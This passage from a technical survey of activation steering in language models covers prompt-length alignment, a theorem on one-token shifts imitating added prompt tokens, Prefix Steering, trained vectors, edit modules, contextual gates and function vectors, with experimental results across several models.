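Suppose the source prompt has 12 tokens and the target has 20, so the alignment matrix has 20 rows. After the model generates 100 tokens, the target has 120 positions, and the matrix doesn't cover the last 100. The experimenter can extend the alignment, drop it, or switch to one uniform vector.

Softmax matching is the easiest to extend to new tokens, because each row depends only on that target token's own state. With resampling or optimal transport, every new token changes the earlier rows. In transport with equal masses, for example, adding a 21st target token reduces each one's mass from 1/20 to 1/21, so the source mass has to be divided again. But the model has already computed keys and values from the old rows, so the experimenter must either rerun the whole text at each step or accept inconsistent rows.

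Even a consistent extension may be a bad idea. A state from the middle of the source prompt helps the model predict that prompt's next word. If it replaces the state of a generated token, the model may continue the source prompt instead of answering the target prompt.

Dropping the alignment limits the direct changes to the prompt's activations, but later tokens can still attend to them, so the effect can extend beyond the prompt. Adding a uniform vector, as in CAA, or applying a map, as in AcT, requires no alignment matrix, but the total change then grows with the length of the text.

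### A shift that acts like an added prompt token

An ordinary instruction also acts only through the prompt, since it is not inserted again at every generation step. *One Token Can Be Enough* examines when shifting one existing token's state can have the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

The analysis covers one attention head. The token that is reading the context has a query $q$, and every token $j$ in the context has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ compute keys and values from the states. The head's output is

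$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Let $t$ be the state at the last prompt token and $p$ the state of a token that an experimenter could add after it. To stand in for both tokens, a shifted version of $t$ needs an attention weight of $a_t + a_p$ and a value equal to the weighted average of their two values. The following shift achieves this:

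$$r = \lambda\,(p - t) + c\,z, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

The first part is ordinary blending, which moves $t$ part of the way towards $p$. This gives the right value but always too little attention. The second part corrects the attention using a direction $z$ that changes the token's key without changing its value. The number $c$ sets the attention weight to exactly $a_t + a_p$.

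For example, suppose $a_t = 1$, $a_p = 3$, and all other tokens have a total weight of 6. The two tokens together would receive 40% of the attention. Blending alone, with $\lambda = 0.75$, gives the shifted token a weight of $3^{0.75} = 2.28$, or 28% of the attention. The second part has to raise this weight to 4 to reach 40%.

By the theorem, a suitable shift exists if some direction $z$ satisfies $W_V z = 0$ and $q \cdot W_K z \neq 0$. This condition is mild for a single head. If states have 4,096 entries and values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the attention score.

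The other assumptions are more restrictive. The proof holds the query and all other states fixed and leaves out normalization and position information. All heads in a layer receive the same shifted state, so one shift would have to work for all of them, and an exact solution may not exist. Changing one layer also changes the states in later layers. The theorem therefore shows that steering can imitate a prompt at one point in the computation, not that the two are equivalent.

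### Why the match is hard to keep

The shift $r$ is made for one query, but each generated token has a different query. The match still holds if the change in the query is orthogonal to both the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$ and the change that $r$ makes to the key. A 128-dimensional query can therefore vary in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. For other changes, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries that preserve the match.

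A second theorem covers an instruction of $m$ tokens and a shift at $k$ existing positions. Adding the same $r$ at all $k$ positions multiplies their attention weights by the same factor and adds the same vector to their values. A single shift can therefore match the total weight and average value of the larger group, under the same condition on $z$.

This match is harder to keep, because guaranteeing it now requires the relative weights of all $k + m$ tokens to stay the same. The change in the query must be orthogonal to as many as $k + m$ directions. A 20-token instruction and 30 steered positions could take up 50 of the 128 dimensions, and with 128 or more tokens there may be no dimensions left for the query to change in. The match can sometimes hold even when this condition isn't met.

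Experiments on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B agree with this account, even though the real model includes normalization and position information. A shift fitted to one query had very small error on queries in the matching set and larger error on queries farther from that set. Errors also tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens, so steering more positions doesn't make a vector's effect more like a prompt's.

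A further result gives an exchange rate between the number of positions and the strength. If an experimenter adds $\lambda r$ at a set of positions $S$, the matching strength at a single position $j$ is

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If two steered positions receive 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention, matching the effect of steering both at strength $\lambda$ requires $4\lambda$ at the first alone or $\tfrac{4}{3}\lambda$ at the second alone. The match is exact if $r$ does not change the attention scores. In a test that replaced 128 steered positions with one, the predicted strength gave the lowest average error of the strengths tried. It isn't necessarily the best strength for controlling behaviour, because reproducing full steering exactly would also reproduce its side effects.

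### Prefix Steering in practice

Prefix Steering applies a vector only at the last prompt token and, if the span is longer than one, at the first few generated tokens. For example, a span of five covers the last prompt token and the first four generated tokens.

The behavioural tests use ordinary difference-in-means vectors, not the theorem's shifts, which depend on the exact prompt and query. In OLMo 3 7B, the two kinds of vector were only partly aligned, so the theorem motivates the method without explaining its results. *One Token Can Be Enough* calls the vectors "highly correlated" in its main text, but its appendix describes only partial alignment.

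The experimenters tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a mathematics solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain-text answer. They measured general ability by accuracy on the mathematics problems for the last two tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the others. They steered the models either by adding a vector or by using COAST, which sets the angle between a state and the steering direction while keeping the state's norm.

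Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and generally preserved more of the model's ability. The formatting tasks are the most informative, because the model could write up to 4,096 tokens and the format mattered only at the end. Prompting did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Prompting may have been weaker on plain-text answers because models already tend to box mathematical answers, and asking for plain text goes against that tendency.

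Full steering still gave stronger control in some cases, and the comparison may understate its performance. The experimenters tried only four strengths for added vectors, each ten times the one before, and an intermediate strength might have preserved more of the model's ability. The safety test also used only harmful requests, so refusing harmless ones too would not directly lower a model's score.

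It is unclear why the effect lasts. The changed activations may keep influencing later tokens through attention, or the first few generated words may lead the model to continue in the same way. An experimenter could test this by giving the unsteered model the opening that the steered model wrote and letting it continue. If the behaviour persists, the text alone is enough to sustain it.

### Training a vector for a few prompt tokens

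Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for use on a few prompt tokens. Their preferred version applies vectors to the first two and last two tokens, which are easy to find in a prompt of any length. It trains the direction and strength together, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for a strength.

The evaluation used AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers. The overall score is the same 0-to-2 score as in the HyperSteer results, and a separate concept score measures only how well the answer includes the concept. In a test with 10 concepts and short prompts, steering all prompt tokens of Gemma2-9B gave the highest concept score (1.41, versus 1.14 for steering four tokens) but a lower overall score than steering four tokens (0.71 versus 0.92).

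Bao and colleagues then tested the vectors on school mathematics problems in prompts of about 1,000 tokens:

| | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy, steering all prompt and output tokens | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy, steering four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Overall steering score, all tokens | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
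| Overall steering score, four tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Full steering almost destroyed the models' ability to solve the problems. Steering four tokens did much less damage, but in the two smaller models it also had a weaker effect on these long prompts. An experimenter who steers only a few tokens should therefore test prompts as long as those the model will be given in practice.

Bao and colleagues warn that vectors made for full steering, including difference-in-means vectors, cannot simply be moved to a few prompt tokens. Prefix Steering reuses such vectors successfully, but it chooses a new strength for each span. Its tasks also involve changing an answer's tone, safety or format, which may be easier to do from one token than introducing an unrelated concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

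### Learning an edit from the other prompt's outputs

Another approach uses the second prompt only during training. The small network that Im and colleagues train to reproduce the other prompt's next-token probabilities, called an edit module, reads the state $h_j$ at each position and adds an edit:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + F(h_j).$$

$F$ acts at one layer near the middle of the model. Since it uses only the current token's state, it can edit a target of any length without a source prompt. It has separate output weights for adding and removing the prompt change, which here was the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

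Training on outputs worked better than training on activations, but some of the difference may come from where the modules acted. The module trained on outputs could edit every token, while the one trained on activations edited only the final question and the response.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering vectors either to match the activations that an instruction produces or to make the instructed response more likely. Which method worked better depended on the behaviour. For personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, matching activations did slightly better at one layer (91.1 versus 89.6). For format instructions in Phi-3-mini, it did much worse (29.3% versus 62.8%). They attribute this to some instructions changing activations in ways that a single direction cannot reproduce.

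To test the findings from the edit module, Im and colleagues patched the models' own activations between the two runs. Because the prompts differed in length, the researchers matched response tokens by their position in the response. Patching the question and filler tokens together closed 16.2% of the gap between the two runs' predictions in Gemma-4-E4B and 19.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Patching either set of tokens, or both, had about 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens.

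These scores describe next-token probabilities along an existing response. They don't show what the model would write with the edit in place, because one changed word can alter everything after it. The study also covers only one kind of suggestion, so a new change to the prompt would probably need a new module.

### Gates that set the strength from context

A gate keeps the steering direction fixed but decides at each token how strongly to apply it. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use a simple linear gate at every layer:

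$$h \leftarrow h + (w\cdot h + b)\,d.$$

Here $d$ is a difference-in-means direction, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. The gate works the same way for prompt tokens and generated tokens, so the alignment problem does not arise. It can also give a negative strength, which pushes a state in the opposite direction. Heyman and Vandeputte's gate cannot do this within one steered response because it sets negative outputs to zero.

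Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine models with nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or humorous writing. Gates beat a constant strength in every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points. The gains were larger when they combined a language with a behaviour, as in this table of average scores for following both and answering the question:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.4 |
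| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

In two Llama models, steering with two constant vectors cut average accuracy on four knowledge tests from 70.7% to 41.6%. With jointly trained gates, average accuracy was 63.9%.

The improvement from training the gates together is convincing because both versions use the same directions and the same kind of gate. The comparison with constant strengths is less clear because the constant method uses one strength for all layers, while the gates can learn a different strength for each layer and each token. In Heyman and Vandeputte's personality tests, constant vectors trained at every layer did about as well as vectors whose strength varied by token, so part of the gain may come from tuning the strength for each layer.

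### Function vectors and task vectors

The simplest way to transfer activations between prompts is to copy a single vector that represents a task. Two methods get this vector from prompts with worked examples, such as several countries and their capitals. A task vector is one state from such a prompt, and it replaces a state in a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the experimenter adds it to a state in the new prompt.

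Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested these methods as part of a study of up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared the accuracy with the vector to the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered more than a given share of that accuracy:

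| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they are the best results across many layers and, for function vectors, across many strengths and numbers of heads. The best settings also varied widely. In Mistral-7B, the function vector for capitals began to work only with 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, although the method is based on the assumption that a few heads carry the task. Models trained to follow instructions did better with function vectors but worse with task vectors, and Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained the variation.

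Even when there is a clear place to put the vector, the same transfer can succeed in one model and fail in another, so the experimenter has to test it on the model they want to steer.

### Choosing a method by kind of property

The table gives a reasonable first choice for three kinds of property, and separates what experiments have tested from what I infer from them.

| Property | First choice | Tested | Inferred |
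|---|---|---|---|
| Style of the whole text, such as language, tone or refusal | One vector at the last prompt token, over a longer span if the effect is too weak, or gates for several properties at once | Short spans, uniform vectors and gates all work in several models | Matching individual tokens would add little |
| A fact about one entity | A state or vector at the last token of the entity's name | Patching there can change which concept the model uses | Steering must act again when the model repeats the name |
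| A relation between entities | Separate changes at each entity, matched by role | Averages can lose who did what, and matching by role has worked for simple patterns | The same approach would work for steering ordinary text |

Changing a fact about one entity is difficult because the model may mention the entity again as it generates text. Suppose an experimenter changes the state at "Vienna" in a prompt so that the model treats the city as being in France. When the model writes "Vienna" in its answer, it computes a new state from the unchanged word. Attention to the altered first mention can carry the change into that state, but the original fact may also return. SAKE changes the state at the last token before an answer, which avoids this problem when the answer follows immediately. The function vector for capitals also doesn't show whether a changed fact would last, because it carries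 a rule for any country rather than a fact about one.

Adding the same vector at every position cannot reverse a relation, as the earlier example with the lawyer and the author shows. The third entry of each state was 1 for the person who saves and −1 for the person saved, so reversing the roles requires adding −2 to this entry at "lawyer" and +2 at "author".

In principle, a linear gate with a direction of (0, 0, 1) and a strength of −2 times the third entry could make both changes without matching any tokens. But it would also reverse every other relation in the text that used the same entry, so an experimenter who wanted to change only one relation would still need to choose the positions. Gurgurov and colleagues tested gates only on properties such as language, style and safety, so their use for relations remains untested.
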